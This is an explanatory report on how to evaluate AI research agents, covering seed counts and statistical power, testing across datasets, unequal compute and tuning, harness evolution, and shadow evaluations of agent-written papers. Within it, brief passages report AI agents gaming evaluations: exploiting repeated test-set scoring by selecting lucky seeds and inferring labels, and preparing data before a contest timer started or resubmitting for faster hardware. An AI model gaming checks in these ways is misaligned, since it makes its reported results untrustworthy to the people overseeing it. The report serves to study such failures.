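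Access to the files didn't guarantee that reviewers would use them well. Reviewers who could inspect the files gave the compiler paper with 67 missing benchmarks an average score of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. Zhang and colleagues say the mismatch becomes clear once someone inspects the code and outputs. That may be true for a person who checks, but the mismatch evidently did little to lower the paper's score.

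The manuscript-only reviewer gave Codex's 12-item pilot a 6.3, and none of the 117 papers scored higher. This happened even though narrow evidence should be easier to catch than a false benchmark count, since an honest manuscript includes the number of datasets and seeds the agent used. Both kinds of AI reviewer tended to reward honesty about negative results, which the team says human reviewers would not count as a strength. Admitting that a study is small may therefore have raised its score.

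### How many seeds a comparison needs

The invented example from the start of this report had one run of each method, with scores of 71.2 and 70.4. How much such a gap means depends on σ, the standard deviation of a method's score from one seed to the next. The average of s runs has a standard deviation of σ/√s. If both methods get s seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

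SE = σ × √(2/s)

The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With one seed per side, the standard error of the difference is 1.41σ, so the difference is less certain than either score.

Suppose σ is 0.8 points, the same as the observed gap. If the new method were only as good as the baseline, it would still win by at least 0.8 points in 24% of single-run comparisons. If it were 0.8 points better, it would lose 24% of them.

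A usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of the observed gaps to clear that line, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap δ must therefore be 2.8 standard errors:

δ = 2.8 × σ × √(2/s)

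Solving for s gives

s ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes about 16 seeds per side, and detecting half that gap takes about 64.

| Seeds per side | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.41σ | 4.0σ |
| 3 | 0.82σ | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 0.63σ | 1.8σ |
| 10 | 0.45σ | 1.3σ |
| 16 | 0.35σ | 1.0σ |
| 64 | 0.18σ | 0.5σ |

These figures treat σ as known. An experimenter who estimates it from the same runs needs slightly more seeds, and one with a single run per side can't estimate it. If σ were 2 points, a fairly ordinary value in the ParetoRSI-Gym tests, confirming a gap of 0.8 would take about 100 seeds per side.

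Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed. The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a formula for this that comes to about 8 × (σ_d/δ)² pairs of runs, where σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair and δ is the gap to detect. If a seed that raises one method's score tends to raise the other's, much of its effect cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, σ_d equals σ, and eight pairs are enough to detect a gap of one standard deviation. With no correlation, the formula gives 16 again. ResearchArena's advice to share a seed between methods was therefore sensible, but it only helps if the agent repeats the comparison with other seeds.

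These problems were known before coding agents began writing papers. As Reveron-Fonseca (2026) recounts in *Memory or a Clock?*, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that results in deep reinforcement learning can change with the seed and with details of the code. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues made a similar case for machine learning benchmarks in general. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), by Colas and colleagues, gives an example comparing two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm, one of which adds random noise to its actions and the other to its internal parameters. The difference between them was not statistically significant with five seeds each, but it was with ten (p = 0.0037), when the averages were 3,690 and 5,323. That gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, for which the formula above gives ten seeds.

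The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of seeds. Reveron-Fonseca trained small agents to find a ball in a grid world and estimated that about ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate, while a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would require about a hundred. Randomness in the test episodes caused 76% of the variation in that verdict.

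A single attempt can also give a misleading picture of a research agent's ability. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted five research tasks three times each and beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts. In that attempt, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the published human method's 0.463. Its average over all three attempts at that task was 0.329, below the baseline's 0.448.

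### Why more seeds don't widen a claim

Extra seeds make a measurement more precise, but only for the dataset and model that the agent tested. Reveron-Fonseca shows why by separating the variation between training seeds from the variation between maps. For a claim about new maps, the uncertainty includes the variation between maps divided by the number of maps, and retraining with more seeds doesn't reduce that term.

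A similar formula applies to datasets. Suppose a method's true gain over the baseline differs from one dataset to another, with a standard deviation of τ. An agent tests it on k datasets with s seeds per side on each. As an estimate of the average gain on datasets of that kind, the result has a variance of

Var = τ²/k + 2σ²/(k × s)

More seeds shrink only the second term. With one dataset, the uncertainty can never fall below τ, even after a million runs.

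Suppose the standard deviation across seeds (σ) is 0.8 points, the standard deviation of the method's effect across datasets (τ) is 2 points, and the agent has 64 training runs. If it uses them all on one dataset, with 32 seeds per side, the standard error of the method's estimated average effect across datasets is 2.01 points. If it spreads them over eight datasets, with four seeds per side on each, the standard error is 0.73 points. The second plan gives a much better estimate of how the method will do on other datasets, though the first is better for the narrower question of whether it works on that one dataset.

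The agent also can't estimate τ from one dataset, so it can't tell whether it has found a general improvement or one specific to that dataset. Running even a hundred seeds on the Qwen models that improved under random rewards would have given a very precise estimate, but the conclusion about language models in general would still have been wrong.

The formula assumes that the datasets are a fair sample of those the claim covers. Results on eight sets of competition mathematics problems would be little evidence about programming, however many seeds the agent used. Similarly, testing one small model on eight datasets would not show what happens with a large model.

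### A benchmark that tests scope

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which a method has to work in several settings to score well. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each, an agent tries to improve one component, such as a training objective, while most of the surrounding code stays fixed. Every task has at least three human baselines and at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. Where results vary noticeably between runs, the evaluation uses several seeds.

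Full-size experiments would often be too expensive, so the team shrank some of them. It accepted a smaller version only if the existing baselines ranked in the same order as in the published results. This check is reasonable, although a new method might still respond differently from the baselines when scaled up.

The scoring penalizes uneven results. On each measure, the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, which is the nth root of the product of the n setting scores. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three settings has a geometric mean of 0.43, below the best baseline's 0.5, even though its ordinary average is 0.63. A method that does no better than the worst baseline in even one setting scores 0 for the whole task.

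Five models took the full test, each with up to three trial runs per task. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best human baselines averaged 42.6, short of 50 partly because different methods do best in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 with its first attempt and 36.0 with its final one, the highest of the five, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9. The agents beat the human average in some areas, including optimization, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human baselines 41.3. All five models now have successors, which would probably score higher.

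Lyu and colleagues also checked whether improvements carried over to settings the agents couldn't see. They tried two intensive ways of searching for better methods. One kept a population of candidate programs and repeatedly altered the best, and the other trained the model itself on the results of its experiments. Both systems received scores from two of the three settings. Scores in those two held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden one fell. A write-up based only on the visible settings could have accurately reported progress for a method that was getting worse in the hidden one.

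Ordinary refinement did better. Most agents that revised their methods after a few trial runs narrowed the gap between their results in familiar settings and in one chosen to be different. The problem seems to come from long searches against only a few scores, and the obvious remedy is to use more varied scores.

Agents had trouble using small experiments to predict the results of larger ones. On five tasks about pretraining language models, the team let them divide a compute budget among models of 51 million to 345 million parameters before a final test. Scores generally fell, and only GPT-5.4 improved, even though this freedom should have helped agents by letting them try many ideas on small models and scale up the best. Five tasks are not many, but the result suggests that agents are poor judges of which small-scale gains will hold at larger scale.

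### From a chat dataset to mathematics, code and a larger model

An experiment at Anthropic tested whether methods that agents had developed on one dataset also worked elsewhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

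The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with four billion. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

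The agents worked on a chat dataset where the task was to predict which of two responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

These scores came from test data whose answers the agents couldn't see, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time. Wen and colleagues say this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Another trick was to change one prediction at a time and work out the correct answer from the change in score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that exploited the setup in these ways, but a high score on the chat data was still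 weak evidence of a general method.

The researchers therefore applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed themselves to tune the settings but not to add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on programming |
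| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second best | 0.75 | worse than no improvement |

Both methods had looked successful on the chat data, but only the best one carried over to both mathematics and programming. It recovered only half as much of the gap on programming, but that was still double what the best human-tuned method recovered. The second method worked on mathematics but made results worse on programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

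The original test data already included questions from different sources to reveal methods that only worked on familiar material. Wen and colleagues found that this was not enough, because some shortcuts also worked on the unfamiliar questions in the same task. On mathematics, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. A harder set of problems can share the weakness of the easier set, so the researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

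In the last test, the researchers tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different dataset of chat preferences. The method estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels and corrects the doubtful ones. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original data, well below 0.97, so this result doesn't show that the agents' best idea failed. The method that did best on mathematics and programming was apparently never tried on the larger model. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. The researchers suspect their own setup, because they used only a simple way of eliciting the model's preferences between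 responses, and the resulting signal was too weak to correct the labels.

The evidence supports a claim about two small Qwen models and three kinds of task, with one method that worked on all three. It doesn't yet support a claim about large models. Wen and colleagues similarly note in their report that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were found on.

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce 10 kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception and flattery. The study scored each method on multiple safety benchmarks, which makes it harder to succeed through a quirk of one, and checked that general ability largely survived. The paper reports that the strongest methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and also generalized. But Anthropic says the team did not test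 whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, and it leaves further study of production-grade models to future work.

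## Unequal compute, data and tuning: when the comparison explains the gain

More seeds and datasets don't help if the new method always gets more training, better data or more careful tuning than its baseline.

Research on harnesses gives an example. A harness is everything around a language model that makes it work as an agent, including its instructions, tools and memory, and the code that controls what it does next. The same model can do much better or worse with a different harness. Developers used to improve harnesses by hand, reading records of failed attempts and changing the prompts or code. In 2026 several groups published methods for automating this process, which is known as harness evolution.

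In each round of the search, an agent attempts a set of tasks with the current harness, and a second agent reads summaries of the attempts and rewrites the harness. The first agent then tries the same tasks with the new version. If the tasks come with automatic tests, the search keeps the highest-scoring version at the end.

By the end of the search for a better harness, the agent has attempted every task several times, and several attempts will usually solve more tasks than one with any harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies did not compare evolved harnesses with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts. Those studies also measured the final harness on the benchmark that had guided the search.

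### Five attempts each

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The original harness gave the model only a command line. The researchers allowed every approach five attempts per task and averaged two full runs for each of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

In one condition, the agents had to choose a final answer without access to the tests. In the other, the tests guided any revisions, and a task counted as solved if at least one of the five attempts passed. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

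| Approach | Without tests | With tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last, original harness | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution, one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With tests, harness evolution raised the solve rate by 11.4 points over a single attempt with the original harness. Five separate attempts with the original harness raised it by 14.4 points, so repeated attempts could account for the whole gain without any improvement in the harness's design.

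On a single attempt, the evolved harness scored 69.7%, 2.1 points above the original. That small lead is doubtful because the harness had been selected during the search by its score on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues also compared the 69.7% with the 82.0% from separate attempts, but that comparison is unequal because, for the 82.0%, the tests had already been used to pick out the successful attempts from each set of five.

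The results show that harness evolution had no clear advantage, but they are weaker evidence that it was worse. Its lower average came from GPT-5.4 mini, and without that model it would have almost matched separate attempts. When the budget was doubled to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, harness evolution still solved fewer tasks than separate attempts did (86.5% compared with 88.7%). The team did not count the compute used to rewrite the harness, which favoured harness evolution slightly.

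They then split the benchmark, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. On the final tasks, the evolved and original harnesses both averaged 63.2%. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which introduced the method they tested, reports "strong cross-task and cross-model generalization". The two findings may not conflict directly, because Wang and colleagues had switched off a component that looks for good harnesses elsewhere, and a test of 34 tasks could miss a modest gain.

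The rewritten harnesses suggest why gains might not carry over to other tasks. When the second agent tailored a harness to a single task, it often wrote the solution to a past failure into the instructions. For a token-counting task, for example, it added facts about the dataset's columns and settings. Such additions help only when the same task is run again.

Harness evolution did better on games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness as it played. Both versions could make up to 2,000 moves per game, but writing and running tools did not count as moves, so the two may have used quite different amounts of compute. On five longer games, where 12 hours had to cover both playing and rewriting, the gain was smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7.

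### Three ways to favour a method

Harness evolution got an advantage from extra attempts, which are a form of compute. Suppose that out of 100 problems, an agent always solves 60, never solves 20, and has a one-in-four chance of solving each of the other 20 on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, it will solve 65 on average. With five, it will solve an average of 60 + 20 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or about 75, even though the agent is the same. Longer training can have a similar effect, which is why Epoch adjusted for training time in InnovationEval.

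Data can also explain a gain. Suppose an agent invents a training method and cleans up the training examples along the way. It reports 74% for the new method on the clean data and 70% for the baseline on the original data. The full set of results might look like this:

| | Original data | Cleaned data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 70% | 73% |
| New method | 71% | 74% |

Cleaning the examples adds three points and the method adds one, but the agent ran only two of the four combinations of data and method, so it can't tell how much each contributed. It would have the same problem if it had added examples instead of cleaning them.

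Information in a prompt can give a similar advantage. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite programs to find better solutions. One of them, ShinkaEvolve, comes with a prompt that contains many expert hints for a puzzle about packing circles into a square. It matched its published result in all three runs with the hints but in only one of three without them. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a rival system without the hints would have been at a disadvantage.

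Unequal tuning can also make a new method look better than the baseline. Most methods have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone has to choose before training. Suppose an agent tries forty configurations of its new method and only one of the baseline. If both methods are equally good and scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of forty will be about 2.16 standard deviations above average, so the new method will appear to be about 4.3 points better.

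The calculation is the same as for picking the best of n seeds, but the advantage of a good learning rate, unlike that of a lucky seed, persists when the run is repeated with new seeds. Rerunning the winning configuration would therefore confirm the score without showing that the baseline could have gained just as much from tuning.

### Agents as tuners

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents eight powerful chips for 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark. But among the three agents analysed in detail, hyperparameter tuning was the most common strategy, and changes designed for the particular scientific problem were rare. The better scores are useful, but an agent would have to separate the effect of a new scientific idea from the effect of tuning before crediting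 the idea with a gain.

An agent may also leave a baseline poorly tuned out of habit. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), just telling a research agent called AIDE how to tune hyperparameters improved its scores in 7 of 9 machine learning competitions.

The image classifier contest shows how much a baseline's settings can matter. Each model had to reach 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record program, so the organizers gave them an older one, and both then cut the training time by about 23%.

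The organizers credit most of that gain to a shorter training schedule. But they had lengthened the older program's schedule beforehand, because the original sometimes fell short of 94% and the models wasted time trying to fix it. Part of the gain therefore came from removing training that the organizers had added. The shorter schedule may also explain less of the gain than they think, since the models' cuts would save only 7 to 14% of the time if training time is proportional to the number of passes through the data.

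Claude Fable 5 started from the record program and cut its time by 22.0% on the contest's own timer. The reduction fell to 7.6% after the organizers removed changes that they considered gaming, such as preparing data before the clock started. In some runs Fable 5 had also resubmitted its program repeatedly to try to get a faster machine. The remaining improvement came mainly from training on shrunken images first, a technique already used in other image contests. This is still a change of method, and the two older models had considered it but never tried it.

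### How the best score grows with tuning

A gap between two tuned methods means little unless readers know how many configurations researchers tried for each. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best score for every number of configurations, from one up to the number the researchers ran.

Suppose a researcher has tried N randomly chosen configurations. Let F(v) be the share of them that scored v or less. If someone draws n configurations at random, the chance that all of them score v or less is F(v)ⁿ. The chance that the best score is exactly v is therefore F(v)ⁿ minus the chance that all n score below v. Writing F(v⁻) for the share that scored below v, the expected best is

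E(best of n) = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the different scores observed. The formula uses runs that the researcher has already done, so it adds no computing cost.

In an invented example, two methods have five configurations each. Method A is easy to tune and scores 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. Method B is sensitive to its settings and scores 52, 58, 66, 72 and 76.

| Configurations tried | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
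| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 74.1 |

A is the better choice for someone who can try only one or two configurations, and B is better for someone who can try three or more. Readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 72 and 76.

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real methods for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about ten configurations, and the neural network had the higher expected score for larger budgets. In another comparison, of three ways of representing words, one was best below two hours of training, another between about six hours and a day, and the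 third at around ten days.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives a biased estimate, and found that the estimate tends to be too low. The formula lets the same configuration be drawn more than once, which wastes some of the n tries. Averaging over every possible set of n different configurations removes the bias. In the invented example, this raises both methods to 71.0 at two configurations, so A's one-point lead there disappears. The basic point still holds, but the exact crossing point of two curves can be unreliable with so few configurations.

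### The same problem in human research

Human researchers were making unequal comparisons long before AI agents could. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM, a design from 1997, against two newer designs with better published results. These were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. They tuned all three with the same automatic system, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

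The table shows the perplexity of models with roughly 24 to 28 million parameters on a standard collection of news text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result | After the same automatic tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.0 is reliable in this setup, so even its lead over NAS was probably real. They think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they consider nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. But on a third dataset, where they had to cut training short, the LSTM was about level with the highway network.

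*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Most of the many proposed variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat one of the original versions. Repeating the study would take almost seven years on a single chip, which helps explain why few researchers check comparisons this carefully.

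A more recent example concerns optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

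Several of those papers had used a baseline that takes its settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that baseline made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. An optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed just because its developers had chosen a better learning rate for it.

For their own comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and continued until nothing improved. They then worked out how much data AdamW would need to match each optimizer's result:

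speedup = data AdamW needs / data the new optimizer needs

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned baseline, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. One of them, Muon, averaged 67.0% on a set of standard tests, compared with 67.2% for AdamW, so its faster training had no visible benefit there. The developers of another optimizer, Soap, who had tuned their baseline separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4, one of the lowest claims and the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

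Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. Weight decay, for example, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer, so a shared value would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Careful studies can still rank optimizers differently. At about the same time as Wen and colleagues, Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues mostly used small batches, which suit training on a few chips, while Wen and colleagues used larger ones, which suit training on many. Both rankings could be right for the hardware that suits their batch sizes.

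### Is any budget fair?

"The same budget" can mean the same number of trials or the same amount of training time. In the film review experiment, one configuration of the neural network took 39 seconds to train and one of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds, on different hardware. If each method gets ten trials, the neural network gets 25 times as much training time.

Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much data an optimizer needed, not by time. They note that the more complex optimizers can make each step take up to 10% longer. At the largest model size they tested, those optimizers needed about a tenth less data, so the extra time could cancel nearly all the benefit.

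Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler approaches on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The better of the simple approaches asks a language model for a batch of programs, then shows it some of the programs that ran and asks for more. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. It also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because it could test many programs at once. A comparison based on time would have favoured it even more.

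Human effort is harder to count. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) compares agents with a baseline that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks. An agent that could change only the settings and architecture reached 0.98 times the baseline's score. One that could rewrite the code reached 1.10 times, and a team of agents that also reviewed and criticized the work reached 1.82 times. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how one weighs four weeks of engineering time against the agents' computing costs. The same difficulty arises in Anthropic's comparison of nine agents with two researchers who had spent a week tuning existing methods.

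Dodge and colleagues accept that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. People have a better idea of which settings to try with a familiar method, so even an equal number of trials can favour that method. Methods with fewer settings are easier to tune and so do better on a small budget. Lucic and colleagues consider this advantage fair because anyone using the methods would experience it too.

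The usual reply to the objection is to report results across a range of budgets and let readers find the one that matches their own. The five longer games in the study by Wang and colleagues show why this helps. Averaging their published scores for GPT-5.4 gives the following:

| Hours used | Fixed harness | Harness rewritten during play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41.0 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
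| 8 | 44.9 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

If the test had stopped after two hours, rewriting the harness would have looked harmful, but the results after the full 12 hours suggest that it helped. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only five games and two runs of each, but any benefit takes several hours to appear.

Curves can be noisy too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) measured how often a model's code was both correct and secure when a program picked the best of several samples. The score was 74.9% with one sample, 78.2% with four, 74.4% with eight and 86.3% with sixteen. Each budget used a fresh set of samples, and with only 119 tasks, picking a different sample on four of them can move the score by 3.4 points. A paper that compared only eight samples with one would suggest that extra sampling doesn't help.

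If producing a curve takes too much compute, Dodge and colleagues offer a simpler rule. When the method with the larger budget wins, the budget might be the reason, but when the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the conclusion. Readers can apply the rule only if they know the budgets, and in a sample of 50 language research papers from 2018, only 10% gave the number of configurations tried.

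### What a log can settle

An agent's log usually shows whether a comparison was unequal. A reviewer can count the training steps, attempts and configurations on each side, and check whether both sides used the same data files. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the unequal treatment.

Sometimes the log has enough information to make the comparison fairer without new runs. If the new method had five attempts per problem and the log recorded each one, a reviewer can work out its score with a single attempt. If the agent tried forty configurations of its method, the average of their scores estimates how well one chosen at random would have done. That average is a fairer match for a baseline with one configuration, although the baseline's default settings may be better than a random choice. But finding out how well the baseline would have done with forty configurations of its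 own requires new runs.

Correcting for unequal training time usually requires a new run too, even if the agent saved copies of the model during training. Training runs often lower the learning rate towards the end, which can improve the score sharply. A copy saved halfway through a long run has not gone through that final stage, so it may look worse than a model from a run planned to be half as long. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change several times during this stage, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

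When the baseline and the new method used different data, someone has to train the baseline on the new method's data, unless the agent already did so. New runs can completely change a conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a test with matched budgets that overturned an agent's headline claim.

A log also doesn't include any tuning done before it began. An agent that copies a baseline's settings from a paper benefits from the work the baseline's developers put into them, and the paper may not report how much they did. Dodge and colleagues estimated this unreported effort for a well-known question-answering model by tuning it again from scratch. They needed about 55 random configurations, or 18 days on one chip, before the expected best score matched the published one. They concluded that the developers had relied on some combination of good intuition and extensive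 tuning, neither of which the original paper had reported.

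## From six failed tests to "no signal exists": two shadow evaluations

Agents can also overgeneralize from failures by trying a few approaches without success and concluding that nothing would work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University and other institutions, describes an agent whose paper made this mistake despite honest data and a long list of limitations.

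### How the evaluations worked

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's human authors then review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

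The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about controlling the personality of language models, and the other about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, open web access and six days, including a one-day extension. They could also get AI reviews of their drafts from three outside tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form.

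The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, but the human reviewers rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, and the paper on unreliable predictions scored 1, the lowest possible score.

### Six approaches in fourteen hours

The lower-scoring paper was about TabPFN, a model known as a prior-fitted network. Its developers train it once, on millions of artificial datasets, and users can then apply it to new tables without further training. For example, a hospital could give it the records of past patients with known outcomes and ask it to predict the outcomes of new patients. But if the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may fall, and the hospital may not find out until much later.

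The agent had to design an alarm for this that went off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm could use labelled old records, unlabelled new ones and anything inside the network, and it had to exploit something specific to prior-fitted networks.

The agent considered six approaches, including statistics based on the network's gradients and its attention to the labelled examples. It rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It never changed direction after that, and wrote a paper about the negative result. Most of its tests used real datasets that it had altered artificially, and it added data with naturally occurring shifts only at the end.

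Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, the lead author of the human paper, reviewed the result. Nguyen agreed that the signals the agent had tried don't work, which matched Nguyen's own experience. But Nguyen objected that concluding from a few failed signals that no internal signal is usable is a "proof by example" fallacy.

It isn't clear how strong the agent's claim was. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent argued no such detector could exist. Nguyen's summary gives a milder version, that internal signals offer no advantage over methods that ignore the network's internals. The team did not release the agent's paper with their study because the human paper was still unpublished. A handful of failed signals can't establish either version of the claim.

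The agent also proposed its own alarm, based only on the network's confidence in its predictions, and reported that it beat two published detectors. That comparison used artificial shifts, where the alarm had an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On real shifts, the alarm's AUROC fell to 0.60, and the agent had not tested the published detectors there. It had written its own version of one of those detectors, although the original code was public.

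### A signal that worked

The human authors did find a usable internal signal. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes CALD, a detector that briefly retrains the network's decoder, the part that turns its internal representation into a prediction.

The retraining has two goals. The network should predict the correct labels for a set of familiar examples, called anchors, and it should also disagree with its own original predictions for the new data. Each goal has a gradient, gₐ for the anchors and gₑ for the disagreement. A small training step of size η changes the error on the anchors by about

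ΔL ≈ −η × (‖gₐ‖² + gₐ · gₑ)

The first term always reduces the error. The second term's effect depends on whether the two goals conflict. If the new data resemble the anchors, the network's outputs can't easily disagree on the new data while staying correct on the anchors. The product gₐ · gₑ is then negative, and the error stays high. If the new data are unfamiliar, the goals barely interfere and the error falls further.

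An unusually low error on the anchors is therefore a warning sign. To set the threshold, CALD repeats the procedure on 50 batches of familiar data. It flags the new batch if its error is lower than about 95% of the errors from those batches.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on seven datasets with harmful shifts and seven with harmless ones. With TabICL, a network similar to TabPFN, it caught at least 99% of harmful batches on six datasets and 71% on the seventh. It did worse with TabPFN, catching only 19% on one dataset and 46% on another. On two of the harmless datasets, it raised false alarms nearly every time with either network.

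One working detector refutes the claim that none can exist, but CALD is weaker evidence against the milder claim that internal signals offer no advantage. A much simpler score, based only on the network's confidence, caught about 95% of harmful batches on average, the same as CALD with TabICL. On harmless shifts, CALD correctly raised no alarm 57% of the time and the simple score 45%, but a single dataset accounts for the entire difference. CALD also benefited from a learning rate that the team chose for each dataset using data with known shifts, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. The milder claim could still be nearly right, but the agent's experiments were not enough to show it.

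### What a negative result can establish

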